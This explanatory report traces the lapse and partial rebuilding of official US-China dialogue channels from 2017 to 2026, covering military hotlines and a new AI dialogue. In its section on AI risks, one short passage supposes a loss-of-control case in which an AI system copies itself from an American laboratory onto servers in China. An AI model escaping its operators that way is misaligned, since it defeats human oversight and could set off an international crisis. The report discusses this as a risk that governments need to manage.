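# The decline of official US-China dialogue since 2017 and its consequences for managing AI risk

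## What official dialogue channels are and what they do

Official dialogue channels are agreed, repeatable ways for the US and Chinese governments to talk to each other, from a yearly meeting of ministers to a telephone line. Roughly one hundred were active by 2016, according to a 2020 paper for the Brookings research institute by Ryan Hass, who had worked on China policy in Barack Obama's White House. Most of the channels went dormant during Donald Trump's first term, which began in January 2017, and later recoveries were partial. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to open a standing dialogue on artificial intelligence (the AI Dialogue, which US texts call the Super Intelligence, or SI, Dialogue) and an AI incident channel, through which either side can alert the other to a serious AI incident. The Chinese wording, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026),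 gives the dialogue a modest purpose, "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits".

The value of an exchange of views depends largely on who takes part and what they have the authority to decide.

### Who talks, and what they can decide

Only the presidents can change the direction of the whole relationship. Hass thinks this matters especially in Beijing, because the Chinese state runs from the top down and officials take their cue from what their leader says at summits. Hass also values summits as deadlines, since officials hurry to finish agreements that the presidents can then announce. The presidents themselves settle little detail, so other people have to prepare the summits and write the plans agreed there. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed to map out an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling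 for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Before the September summit, economic officials had met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

Hass proposes that the White House national security adviser and a Chinese counterpart, working just below the presidents, oversee the relationship and handle disputes privately. This channel works better the closer the Chinese official is to China's president and the more clearly that official speaks for him.

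Cabinet members can commit their own departments and, with the right mandate, several departments at once. The Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED) was a yearly cabinet-level meeting that ran from 2009 to 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED)* (2015), each president named the co-chairs as "special representatives" with authority to coordinate agencies. Henry Paulson, Treasury secretary under George W. Bush, had seen American departments lobby their Chinese counterparts separately, often without success, because many Chinese ministries lacked the power to make the change on their own.

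Working-level dialogues are regular talks on a single subject between officials below cabinet rank. These officials can exchange information, settle procedures and run joint projects, but they cannot make concessions their superiors have not authorised. In one joint project, the two countries' customs services had completed 317 joint validations in China by mid-2014 under a supply-chain security programme, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2014).

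The armed forces have their own channel under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), through which officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Officers can work out how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, but not the political dispute that brought them there. They can also negotiate confidence-building measures, which make intentions easier to read without limiting weapons. In 2014 the two governments were working on two such measures, one for advance notice of major military activities and the other for rules of behaviour during encounters at sea and in the air.

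A hotline is a dedicated, pre-arranged link for urgent messages between leaders, ministries or military commands. It is useful only if the person who answers has the authority to make decisions or can quickly reach someone who does.

Outside government, Track II talks bring together unofficial experts, and Track 1.5 talks add officials acting in a private capacity. Both can only make recommendations. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *2016 Energy Track II Consensus Document* (2016) gave nonbinding advice to national and local governments and to companies, and recorded the points on which participants had failed to agree. This lack of authority leaves experts freer to try out ideas that officials could not yet put forward.

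### One working-level dialogue, step by step

The US-China dialogue on the law of the sea and polar issues was small, and the record of its 2014 round is detailed enough to follow.

The US and Chinese presidents had endorsed the Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED), and their approval extended to the smaller talks under it. Susan Thornton, a former head of the State Department's East Asia bureau, gave an example of how this helped in a 2021 interview with The China Project, *What the U.S. got out of China engagement through the S&ED*. An American under secretary wanted to discuss a new conservation area in Antarctic waters, but the Chinese side would not engage. The Chinese coast guard turned out to have a say in the matter, and the S&ED included coast guard officials. Thornton doubts that the right person would have felt safe meeting Americans without high-level backing.

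Before the two governments could agree on an agenda, each had to negotiate its priorities internally, because diplomats and maritime agencies do not always want the same things. The Congressional Research Service counts this internal negotiation among the benefits of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED).

The meeting took place in Qingdao on 27 and 28 March 2014. Experts from both countries' foreign affairs and maritime agencies exchanged views on the oceans, maritime law and the polar regions. They then reported home, and more senior officials took up the subject. In July, in Beijing, Secretary of State John Kerry and State Councilor Yang Jiechi chaired the S&ED's strategic track, which endorsed the dialogue's work. The track's list of outcomes also includes a promise to keep working together on a protected area in Antarctica's Ross Sea before an international commission met in Hobart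 that October. The State Department does not explain how the Qingdao talks contributed to that promise, but the subject is the same, and the promise gave officials a follow-up task with a deadline. The United States planned to host the next round in 2015.

Daniel Jasper, who co-led an audit of the S&ED's results, calls this a loop, though he warns that this description is too simple. Working-level officials refer an issue they can't resolve to ministers, who discuss it. Senior Chinese officials then send instructions back down, and the next working-level round gets a little further. On this account, even a vague sentence in a joint statement has some use, because a senior Chinese official can turn a priority in it into an order. The ministers' own meeting was too short to do much more, since it lasted two days and some principals told Jasper that they had only a few minutes to speak.

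Some dialogues did much of their work between annual sessions, which were mostly used to check progress. For example, the Joint Liaison Group on Law Enforcement Cooperation planned quarterly meetings in 2014 to update a list of Chinese fugitives, and its members were discussing a manual for joint investigations.

### What the talking is for

Hass lists four purposes of diplomatic dialogue with China: clarifying each side's main priorities and its concerns about the other's actions, coordinating where interests align, influencing how Chinese leaders identify and pursue their interests, and reducing the risk of conflict.

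Clarifying concerns can change a negotiation. Rorry Daniels, who worked on the same audit as Jasper, told The China Project about talks on increasing air traffic between the two countries. The American negotiators arrived with a theory of what was holding the Chinese side back, but learned that the Chinese officials saw quite different obstacles. Kerry's favourite example of coordination was climate change. Opening the last S&ED in June 2016, he recalled that the two countries had been at odds at the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference. He credited long hours of joint work for their later announcement of emissions targets, though he was praising a process he helped to run. *Joint Opening of 2016 S&ED* (Kerry and Lew, 2016) also cites the Ebola outbreak of 2014.

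Hass wrote his list of purposes from Washington's side, since one of them is to influence Chinese leaders. American officials regularly pressed China to write specific regulations, especially on trade and the environment. Chinese officials seldom asked for the equivalent, and Thornton suspects this is because they had heard too often that only Congress can change American law. A Chinese list would probably look different. Hass expected China to want talks resumed as a sign that relations were stabilising, so holding the talks would itself be one of Beijing's aims.

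Reducing the risk of conflict takes two different activities, routine talks and crisis communication. Routine talks follow a calendar, and officials prepare for them over weeks or months. Crisis communication takes place during a dangerous event to prevent misreading and escalation, and it may have to work within minutes, with poor information and no agreed agenda. A government can be good at only one of them. A yearly ministers' meeting is little help to a captain whose ship has just collided with a Chinese vessel, and the two navies will not settle what counts as normal behaviour over a hotline.

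Still, routine talk can prepare people for a crisis. Daniels found that when an unplanned problem came up, American officials with S&ED experience already knew whom to call and what that person cared about. Hass goes further and credits good relationships between key officials for the handling of every difficult issue the two countries have managed well in forty years. Both claims rely heavily on participants' recollections and concern civilian officials more than military commanders. They make it plausible that regular contact helps in an emergency, but they don't show how much.

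### How the network grew

The two governments built up their channels gradually. The Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade (JCCT) dates from 1983 and eventually had about sixteen working groups, on subjects from intellectual property to medical devices. In 2004, Presidents George W. Bush and Hu Jintao committed to a regular forum on "big picture" strategic questions. This became the Senior Dialogue, according to an official's remarks on the website of the USC U.S.-China Institute. Meanwhile, trade between the two countries grew from $116 billion in 2000 to $456 billion in 2010, according to *The Rise and Fall of China-US Dialogues* (Tiezzi, 2023).

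Paulson's complaint in 2006 was that American dealings with China were stuck in what he later called "perhaps a hundred diffuse low-level exchanges". Hass gives a similar figure for the organised network of a decade later, so channels should not be judged by their number. Paulson's answer was the Strategic Economic Dialogue (SED), which the US Treasury secretary led with a Chinese vice premier. Paulson writes in the Paulson Institute's *A Strategic Economic Engagement* that the SED was meant to manage both immediate tensions and the longer-term relationship. It met five times between December 2006 and December 2008.

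In April 2009 Obama and Hu expanded the Strategic Economic Dialogue into the Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED), with an economic track under the Treasury secretary and a strategic track under the secretary of state. The change caused a dispute between the two departments, because Treasury officials suspected the State Department of intruding on their dialogue. But Thornton, who was at the State Department at the time, remembers that American security officials felt Beijing took the security talks much less seriously than the economic ones and hoped that combining the two would correct this.

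The new forum quickly became very large. Twelve American cabinet officials and agency heads attended the first round in July 2009, with fifteen Chinese counterparts. By the seventh round, in June 2015, about 400 Chinese officials travelled to Washington, including 13 ministers and 40 vice-minister-level officials. Each new subject brought in another department that wanted its own conversation. Thornton recalls that one year the organisers curtained off small rooms in the atrium of Washington's Reagan Building to fit everyone in.

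The two governments held the S&ED every year until June 2016 and grouped many smaller dialogues under it. One of these, the Strategic Security Dialogue, brought together senior diplomats and military officers. It held its second round in 2012, according to a joint text in "The World and Japan" Database (2012), and by 2013 it was meeting the day before the S&ED, according to VOA. The State Department's 2014 list also includes talks on counterterrorism, the Middle East, consular affairs and disability, with separate sub-dialogues for Africa, Latin America, South Asia and Central Asia. The JCCT continued alongside the S&ED and held its 27th meeting in November 2016, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). Since the S&ED met in summer and the JCCT in winter, officials could make a commitment at one and check on it at the other.

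By its final round in 2016, the S&ED was producing long lists of outcomes. Vice Premier Wang Yang counted more than 60 economic outcomes that year, in remarks published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2016). China-US Focus' *Climate Change Outcomes of the 2016 Strategic and Economic Dialogue* (2016) reports that another list from that round had 120 entries, over 50 of them on climate, energy and the environment, and that most appeared to repeat earlier agreements. Repeating an agreement may have helped sustain it from one year to the next, but it makes the length of these lists a poor measure of what the talks produced.

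### AI risks that two rivals might need to discuss

Advanced AI gives the two governments several reasons to talk even where they trust each other very little.

One is misuse by third parties. If a criminal gang used a Chinese company's frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) to break into American hospitals' computers, the US government would need to know quickly whether the Chinese state was involved. The records that could show this might be in China.

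Accidents can also cross borders. An AI system that manages shipping orders for an American firm might malfunction and shut down a port in Shanghai. Nobody would have intended harm, but the port's engineers would see only damaging commands from abroad.

Military escalation leaves the least time for dialogue. Software on a patrol aircraft might classify a ship's sudden turn as the start of an attack, and a commander might act on the warning. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The principle is useful, but someone would still have to ask the other side whether a human ordered a particular manoeuvre.

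Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot promptly stop. Such a system might copy itself from an American laboratory onto servers in China. The US government would be tempted to keep this quiet, but it would also have a strong reason to warn China, because Chinese investigators could easily mistake the intrusion for hacking by the US government.

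An emergency line can do little about racing, in which each side shortens its safety testing because it fears that the other is about to pull ahead, since there may be no incident to report. Trump showed some of this pressure in September 2026, when he agreed to the alert system but said that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Routine talks might do more, and Bessent expects the AI Dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. A government may feel able to slow down if it learns that its rival tests carefully, but it may hurry if it learns that its rival does not.

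## How many channels were lost, and how many came back

The AI Dialogue joins a much smaller network of channels than the two governments ran in 2016. It is hard to say how much smaller, because no complete public list of the earlier channels seems to exist.

### Where the figure of one hundred comes from

In 2020 Bloomberg reported that the US and China had about 100 "officially organized exchange forums" when Trump took office in 2017, citing Arthur Kroeber, who had analysed China for almost three decades. Gao Zhikai, a former Chinese diplomat who once interpreted for Deng Xiaoping, gave the same number in the version of the report that ThePrint ran as *With some 100 cancelled meetings and talks, US-China ties sink*. Hass's figure for "distinct and active" channels, published by Brookings, is about the same. *Don't Blink*, a 2025 article from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives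 a slightly lower figure of more than 90.

None of these people lists the channels or explains the count, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They may all be repeating a round number that had circulated among officials for years. Still, Hass worked in the White House when the network was near its largest, and Gao had worked for the Chinese government, so the true figure was probably near one hundred by some reasonable count.

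Official documents give only a partial list of channels. The yearly outcomes of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED) name some individual dialogues. The 2012 text, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, lists, for example, a meeting of legal experts in Beijing in April, a Human Rights Dialogue planned for Washington that summer, and policy planning talks alongside the S&ED. The USC U.S.-China Institute's *Exchange Database* is broader, but its entries are single events, it includes university talks as well as official ones, and the institute asks readers to send in exchanges it has missed. One entry, *U.S.-China Intersessional Strategic Security Dialogue*, covers a meeting of deputy ministers on 19 May 2016. The dialogue's next full round was due in June, so counting events would count that channel twice.

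The total also depends on what counts as one channel. The Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade (JCCT) is a single channel, or about seventeen if each working group counts separately. The 1979 science and technology agreement is even harder to count. *Ties Stabilize While Negative Undercurrents Deepen* (Gupta, 2024) lists around 30 protocols between agencies and 40 sub-agreements under it. Some of those presumably involve regular meetings and others little more than a signature.

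The number of channels in a given year also depends on whether the analyst counts those outside the executive branch. An overview on the Chinese news site Huanqiu includes yearly exchanges between China's legislature and the US House of Representatives, a dialogue between the Chinese Communist Party and the two American parties that had met eight times by May 2015, and a forum for governors that met in Utah, Tianjin and California between 2011 and 2014.

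A channel can also exist on paper long after officials have stopped using it. The two agriculture ministries' Joint Committee on Cooperation in Agriculture met in 2015 and then not again until January 2024. Someone counting in 2016 would reasonably have called it active, but by 2020 it existed in name only. A fair test is whether a channel still meets at roughly its normal interval, so a yearly dialogue that has missed two years running counts as dormant even if nobody has abolished it. Without a list of the hundred channels, though, nobody can apply this test to them all, so the common claim that most went dormant rests on the judgement of people who knew the system.

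### The four dialogues of 2017

The loss is easier to follow at cabinet level, where the meetings left public records. When Trump and Xi first met, at Mar-a-Lago on 6 and 7 April 2017, they agreed to replace the S&ED with four dialogues, which the two governments expected to hold every year. The Trump administration also ended the JCCT that year, and with it the working groups that had connected American and Chinese agencies on commerce, energy, the environment and agriculture.

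Tiezzi points out that the plan was to expand dialogue at cabinet level. But many smaller talks below that level lost the annual meeting that had set their deadlines.

All four dialogues met in 2017:

- The Diplomatic and Security Dialogue, under the secretaries of state and defense on the American side, met on 21 June.
- The Comprehensive Economic Dialogue, under the Treasury and commerce secretaries, met that summer.
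- The Social and Cultural Dialogue, under the secretary of state, met on 28 September.
- The Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, under the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security, met on 4 October.

The date of the economic meeting is uncertain. The September 2019 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Relations* gives June. A roundtable from the scholarly forum ISSF reports that the two sides planned it for July, after a 100-day programme of economic measures agreed after the Florida summit. July fits better because mid-July was 100 days after the summit.

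Three of the four dialogues never met again. The Trump administration effectively declared the economic dialogue dead in November 2017, the month of Trump's state visit to Beijing, according to The Diplomat's *Another US-China Dialogue Bites the Dust* (2018). The law enforcement and cultural dialogues lapsed without any announcement. The Congressional Research Service suggests that vacant senior posts in Washington and the worsening relationship may have played a part.

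Accounts of the Diplomatic and Security Dialogue conflict on who ended it, when, and after how many rounds. A second round planned for Beijing in mid-October 2018 did not take place. The Diplomat, citing the New York Times, reported that China had cancelled and would not make a senior military official available. Hua Chunying, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, said the United States had asked to postpone, according to Euronews (2018). An American official confirmed the cancellation without giving a reason. Both versions could be true if Washington asked for a delay after Beijing declined to send a senior enough officer.

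The postponed round took place in Washington on 9 November 2018. In *Remarks by Secretary of State Michael R. Pompeo* (2018), Pompeo welcomed the Chinese delegation to the "second" dialogue. The Chinese foreign ministry's readout, *Yang Jiechi and Wei Fenghe Attend the Press Conference* (2018), also calls it the second round, and PBS's *U.S., China hold security talks amid trade tensions* describes it as the October meeting on a new date. The Diplomat, however, treated the postponement as the end of the dialogue. Its editor-in-chief, Tiezzi, wrote in 2023 that China had ended it and that all four dialogues had in effect stopped by 2018.

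The official texts therefore show that there were two rounds. The second helped prepare a dinner between Trump and Xi in Buenos Aires on 1 December, which produced commitments on trade and fentanyl, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Relations* (2018).

It is still unclear who ended the dialogue after that. None of the four dialogues had met in 2019 by early September, when the Congressional Research Service updated its report, and Hass lists none of them among the channels that remained in 2020. Hass attributes the general end of diplomatic dialogue to a decision by the Trump administration. Tiezzi blames China in this particular case, but that explains the missed October meeting better than the lack of meetings after November. Neither government seems to have announced an end to the dialogue.

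### What remained in 2020

Hass found three channels still working in 2020: a dialogue on carrying out the "Phase One" trade agreement, a military channel for operational problems, and irregular contact between the presidents. Presidential contact had dwindled that year, and Trump said that summer that he had not spoken to Xi in a long time. The trade dialogue was also faltering. Officials were supposed to review the agreement every six months, but American media reported in August that they had postponed that Saturday's video conference, according to AFP's *US-China trade talks set for Saturday postponed* (2020).

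Three is probably an undercount. For example, the science and technology agreement was still in force because the two governments had renewed it in 2018, although that doesn't show that the officials responsible for its many protocols were meeting. Bloomberg said more loosely that almost all of the hundred forums had ended. These accounts support the claim that most channels were lost, but they are too rough to support a percentage.

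Official dialogue had begun to narrow well before the pandemic. American and Chinese officials had held twelve rounds of trade negotiations by September 2019, but these dealt only with the trade dispute, and officials could not use them to raise questions about fisheries or food safety. James Green, who had worked at the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office, told Bloomberg that for many American agencies a formal dialogue was often the only way to reach their Chinese counterparts.

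The pandemic then removed much of the informal contact. The South China Morning Post reported that behind-the-scenes meetings among current and former officials, executives and academics stopped in 2020, and that regular participants blamed both hostility and travel restrictions. China hosted few foreign visitors until late 2022. The pandemic helps explain why so little replaced the four cabinet-level dialogues, but not why they ended, because all four had stopped meeting before the virus appeared.

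Strategic communication between the US and China had almost entirely broken down by the time Joe Biden became president in January 2021, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Its study relies on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, who had some reason to describe what they inherited as bad, but Bloomberg had reported much the same before the election.

The change of president did not bring the old system back. The South China Morning Post reported in *US-China economic talks 'infinitely far away' with 'emphasis on competition over cooperation'* that Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had no intention of resuming regular high-level economic talks, and that Chinese experts thought their return "infinitely far away". Secretary of State Antony Blinken did not visit China until June 2023, almost two years and five months into the job, whereas each of the previous six secretaries had gone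 within six months.

### What China stopped in August 2022

China made its broadest single cut in dialogue after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. On 5 August 2022 its foreign ministry announced eight measures, cancelling three sets of military talks and suspending five kinds of civilian contact. The right-hand column shows when each resumed, according to Gupta's surveys of the relationship.

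| What China stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Talks between theatre commanders | Video call in September 2024 |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Meeting in January 2024 |
| Meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) | Meeting in April 2024 |
| Cooperation on returning illegal immigrants | Repatriations under way by late 2024 |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases | Unclear |
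| Cooperation against transnational crime | Ministers met in Vienna in February 2024 |
| Counternarcotics cooperation | Working group met in January 2024 |
| Climate talks | Resumed after John Kerry, by then US climate envoy, visited Beijing in July 2023 |

Only four of the eight channels, the military talks and the climate talks, were dialogues in the ordinary sense. The other four were day-to-day cooperation in which officials handled individual cases, so it would be wrong to subtract all eight from the total. If that cooperation stops, an American prosecutor's request for Chinese bank records may go unanswered, but counts of dialogues miss the loss because no annual meeting disappears.

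The gaps also varied in length. The climate talks resumed within a year, while the theatre commanders went more than two years without speaking.

### The rebuilding of 2023 and 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to resume contact when they met in Bali in November 2022. In February 2023, however, a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States, Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing, and the two governments largely suspended the effort until the summer, according to The National Interest's *The Slow, Bumpy Road of U.S.-China Diplomacy*. Xi would not take a call from Biden just after the balloon appeared. By that spring, meetings between the most senior officials were almost the only active channel, according to Gupta (2024) in *Trump's Return Scrambles Outlook*.

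Dialogue began to recover when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Vienna in May 2023. The two met again in Malta in September, and between those meetings Blinken, Yellen, Kerry and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo went to Beijing. Officials then held a series of working-level meetings in the weeks before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. *Biden-Xi Woodside Summit and the Slow Rehabilitation of US-PRC Ties* (Gupta, 2024) gives most of the dates for that autumn.

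The table covers the main civilian channels that started or restarted in this period. The meeting counts include only those Gupta mentions in the three surveys, so the true numbers may be higher.

| Channel | Started or restarted | Meetings and changes |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial issues working group | August 2023 | Commerce ministers reviewed its progress on 16 November 2023 |
| Economic Working Group | 23 October 2023 | First meeting on that date; new talks on balanced growth added in April 2024 |
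| Financial Working Group | 25 October 2023 | First meeting on that date; new exchange on money laundering added in April 2024 |
| Maritime affairs consultations | 3 November 2023 | One meeting |
| Arms control consultations | 7 November 2023 | One meeting; China broke off the consultations in July 2024 |
| Joint Committee on Cooperation in Agriculture | 18 January 2024 | One meeting, the first since 2015 |
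| Counternarcotics Working Group | Late January 2024 | One meeting, which Chinese banks also attended |
| Working group on climate action in the 2020s | After July 2023 | Two meetings by December 2024 |
| Talks on AI | 2024 | Agreed at Woodside |

Some of these groups did practical work early on. At the counternarcotics meeting, the two sides agreed to clamp down on Chinese exports of pill presses, which traffickers use to make fake tablets containing fentanyl. By the end of 2024, China had placed controls on 55 dangerous synthetic drugs and the chemicals used to make them. But a new channel could easily fail. In arms control talks in November 2023, American and Chinese officials discussed notifying each other of missile launches. Eight months later, China ended the consultations, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

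By December 2024 Gupta counted more than 20 "dialogue frameworks", on subjects from finance and agriculture to law enforcement and climate change. That figure isn't directly comparable with the estimates of one hundred channels in 2016, because a framework might contain several smaller groups, as the JCCT did, and the earlier estimates probably counted at least some such groups separately. By either count, the network had grown a great deal since the spring of 2023 but was still well short of its old size.

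The network was also different from the earlier one, because the S&ED and the JCCT stayed closed and the economic, financial, commercial and counternarcotics groups were new bodies with their own mandates. An American agriculture official whose old committee was revived may have been able to return to existing files and contacts, while officials in the new groups first had to settle what their group was for.

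### What survived into 2025 and 2026

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, these arrangements had existed for little more than a year. Early contact was sparse. Wang Yi spoke to the new secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in January, but no Trump official met Wang when he came to New York for United Nations meetings in February. In April the two governments raised tariffs on each other's goods, then held no trade talks for several weeks while each waited for the other to move first.

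A trade dispute brought the two governments back to talks in Geneva in May 2025, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng. They cut tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days and agreed to set up a mechanism for further talks among the three of them. CSIS called this a breakthrough in a fragile channel at the time. The participants were similar in rank to those in the old economic dialogues, but the mechanism was narrower, since it relied on three people and began with one dispute. That July, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told a visiting board of American business leaders that the two countries should establish more channels for communication and consultation, according to CGTN's *Wang Yi calls for more channels of dialogue between China, U.S* (2025).

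In 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to add two economic bodies. A Board of Trade is to choose tariff cuts on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction. The Straits Times reported in November that a Board of Investment will deal with American companies' access to the Chinese market and what Bessent called "increased predictability for Chinese companies". Bessent was still describing the investment board's work in the future tense, so it counts as a channel that exists only on paper until officials have met and settled something.

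The science agreement has outlasted all of these, but only just. The two governments extended it for six months in August 2023 and for another six in February 2024. In December 2024 Gupta described them as still on the verge of renewing it, so it seems to have lapsed for a few months. According to CGTN's May 2026 article *Shifting tech landscape*, they renewed it at the end of 2024 with a narrower scope and new provisions on data, intellectual property and research safeguards. It still covers public health, environmental science and disaster prevention, among other subjects.

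The article from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, presents this as continuity, but many of its recent examples are student visits, teaching seminars and unofficial expert talks. For example, students from Yale and Renmin universities met in Beijing in March 2026. Such meetings may do some good, but neither government can use them to send the other a message or settle a dispute. The article is therefore weaker evidence of continued meetings between government scientists than of continued travel.

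### More summits, fewer working groups

Contact between the presidents has grown much faster than other official dialogue. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, at the White House in September and in Shenzhen in November, and a fourth meeting may follow in Miami in December. In Trump's first term they met three times in 2017, once in 2018 and once more by September 2019.

The number of summits can be a misleading measure of official dialogue. In 2017, Trump and Xi met three times in eight months and Trump frequently called Xi a friend, but this did not keep the four new dialogues going. Biden and Xi met in person only three times in four years, in Bali, Woodside and Lima, yet their officials built more than twenty frameworks in the last two of those years.

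Summits and working groups need different things, so one can happen without the other. A summit needs two presidents who want to meet and a small staff to arrange it. A working group needs officials in several departments who have permission to talk, time to prepare and some confidence that their superiors will not disown them. The Trump administration was short of such people in 2025, when CSIS noted unfilled posts and the removal of working-level staff across the US government. CSIS also said that Trump wanted to deal with Xi directly, whereas Xi preferred envoys to work things out first.

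A summit is useful as a deadline only if officials are already negotiating. With few working groups, the preparation falls to a handful of senior people, which limits what the presidents can achieve. Bessent, for example, helped set up the trade channel and also explained the two boards and the AI Dialogue to an American audience in November 2026. An official covering that many subjects cannot give each the attention a dedicated group would, and a new tariff dispute could easily take up all the available time.

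It is unclear how limited working-level contact is in late 2026. News reports cover the channels that ministers announce and might never mention a useful meeting between two customs officials. Nobody seems to have published a later count to compare with Gupta's figure for 2024, or to have checked which of those twenty-odd frameworks still hold meetings.

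## Military channels and why they fail in a crisis

Military contacts are easier to track than most other official contacts because American law requires the Pentagon to report on them to Congress every year. Recent reports also list calls and meetings that the Chinese side refused. The lines work, but Chinese officials have repeatedly declined to use them when relations were tense, which suggests that the main weakness of these channels is not technical.

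### Lines for urgent calls

The presidential hotline dates from 1998 and is meant for matters that only the presidents can settle. Their staffs normally arrange calls beforehand, and both leaders have to agree to talk, so the line is no help if either does not want to.

The US and Chinese defence ministries opened the Defense Telephone Link in 2008. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2024) reports that the US defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the most senior American officer), an assistant secretary and the commander of American forces in the Pacific all made video calls over it in 2023 and 2024. To arrange a call, the Pentagon asks to speak to a particular person rather than ringing a duty officer, and the Chinese side accepts, declines or does not reply.

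The theatre commanders' link uses the same system. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have five regional theatre commands. The Southern Theater Command covers the South China Sea and the Eastern Theater Command covers Taiwan. The commanders' American counterpart is the head of US Indo-Pacific Command. A direct call lets commanders whose ships and aircraft encounter each other talk without going through their capitals.

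The head of US Indo-Pacific Command went years without speaking to the commanders of China's Eastern and Southern theaters. Admiral John Aquilino, who then held the post, said in October 2023 that he had been asking to speak to them for two and a half years and had "yet to have one of those requests accepted," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. His successor, Admiral Samuel Paparo, spoke to the Southern commander, General Wu Yanan, in September 2024, and Wu attended a conference that Paparo hosted in Hawaii later that month. The Pentagon's list of contacts for 2024 includes no call with the Eastern commander, whose theater would probably run any campaign against Taiwan.

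### Regular talks and written rules

In the MMCA safety talks, which also date from 1998, officers from Indo-Pacific Command and the PLA review recent encounters. Michael Chase, then the Pentagon official responsible for China, said the American side uses the talks to point out Chinese manoeuvres that put its forces at risk, and the Chinese side can raise its own complaints (Department of Defense, *ASD Ratner and DASD Chase Discussion on the CMPR at CSIS*, 2024). The two militaries held a working group and the annual meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and agreed the agenda for the 2027 working group, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). These reviews may improve habits, but they take place weeks or months after an encounter.

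The Defense Policy Coordination Talks cover the whole military relationship. An American deputy assistant secretary usually meets a Chinese major general. In January 2024 they discussed Ukraine, North Korea and the South China Sea. *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* (Kuramitsu, 2024) describes that meeting as the first formal in-person encounter between the two militaries in four years. The talks are nominally annual, but fifteen months passed between the 18th round, in September 2024, and the 19th, in December 2025.

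A newer body, the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, covers how the two militaries should communicate in an emergency. It first met towards the end of Trump's first term and held its fourth round in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon director, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy head of a bureau in the PLA's international office, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Officials of that rank can work out procedures, but in a crisis their superiors would have to decide whether to follow them.

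The two confidence-building measures that the governments were negotiating became voluntary memoranda in 2014. The one on notification also covers new policy documents, and it stayed in use when almost everything else had stopped. In August 2023 the Pentagon briefed China's defence attaché on its new cyber strategy, and in October it briefed PLA researchers in Beijing on its annual report on China's armed forces. The US gave both briefings, so they don't show that China was offering similar information in return.

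The other memorandum sets the rules for encounters, and officers review compliance at the annual MMCA meeting. The memorandum includes no penalty for pilots who break the rules. It also doesn't settle whether American reconnaissance aircraft should be flying near China's coast at all, and those flights are what Chinese officials object to most.

### How often the two militaries meet

Contacts between the US and Chinese militaries peaked in 2014. Paul Haenle, a former White House China director, puts that year's total at 41 in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* (2021). Fulcrum's *China-U.S. High-Level Dialogues* (2023) gives 39, based on Pentagon reports. In the summer of 2014, the Chinese navy took part for the first time in RIMPAC, a large American-led exercise off Hawaii, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*.

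| Year | Contacts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 39 or 41 | Fulcrum and Haenle |
| 2017 to 2020 | Under 20 a year | Haenle |
| 2020 | 4 | Fulcrum |
| 2021 | 4 | Fulcrum |
| 2022 | 7 | Fulcrum |
| 2023 | 3 | Events in the Pentagon's 2024 report |
| 2024 | 13 or 14 | Events in the Pentagon's 2025 report, with or without one omission |
| 2025 | At least 5 | Official statements and news reports |
| 2026, to late November | At least 4 | Official statements and news reports |

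Small differences between sources can come from what each one counts and from gaps in official lists. Fulcrum's figures include academic exchanges as well as high-level dialogues and working meetings, and another analyst might leave some of these out. The MMCA working group and the more senior annual meeting both took place in November 2024, and could count as one contact or two. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) lists thirteen contacts in 2024 but omits the September policy talks in Beijing, which U.S. Indo-Pacific Command announced at the time.

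The figures for 2025 and 2026 are minimums, so they do not show that contacts fell from 2024. The five contacts in 2025 began with MMCA talks in Shanghai in April. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held a video call with his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, in September, according to *From Pandemic to Purges* (2026). The two met in Malaysia that autumn, after the Trump-Xi meeting in South Korea, and spoke again soon afterwards. The policy talks followed in December. The crisis working group probably met in 2025 too, since its second round was in October 2024 and its fourth in November 2026. The four contacts in 2026 are that fourth round, two MMCA working groups and the annual MMCA meeting.

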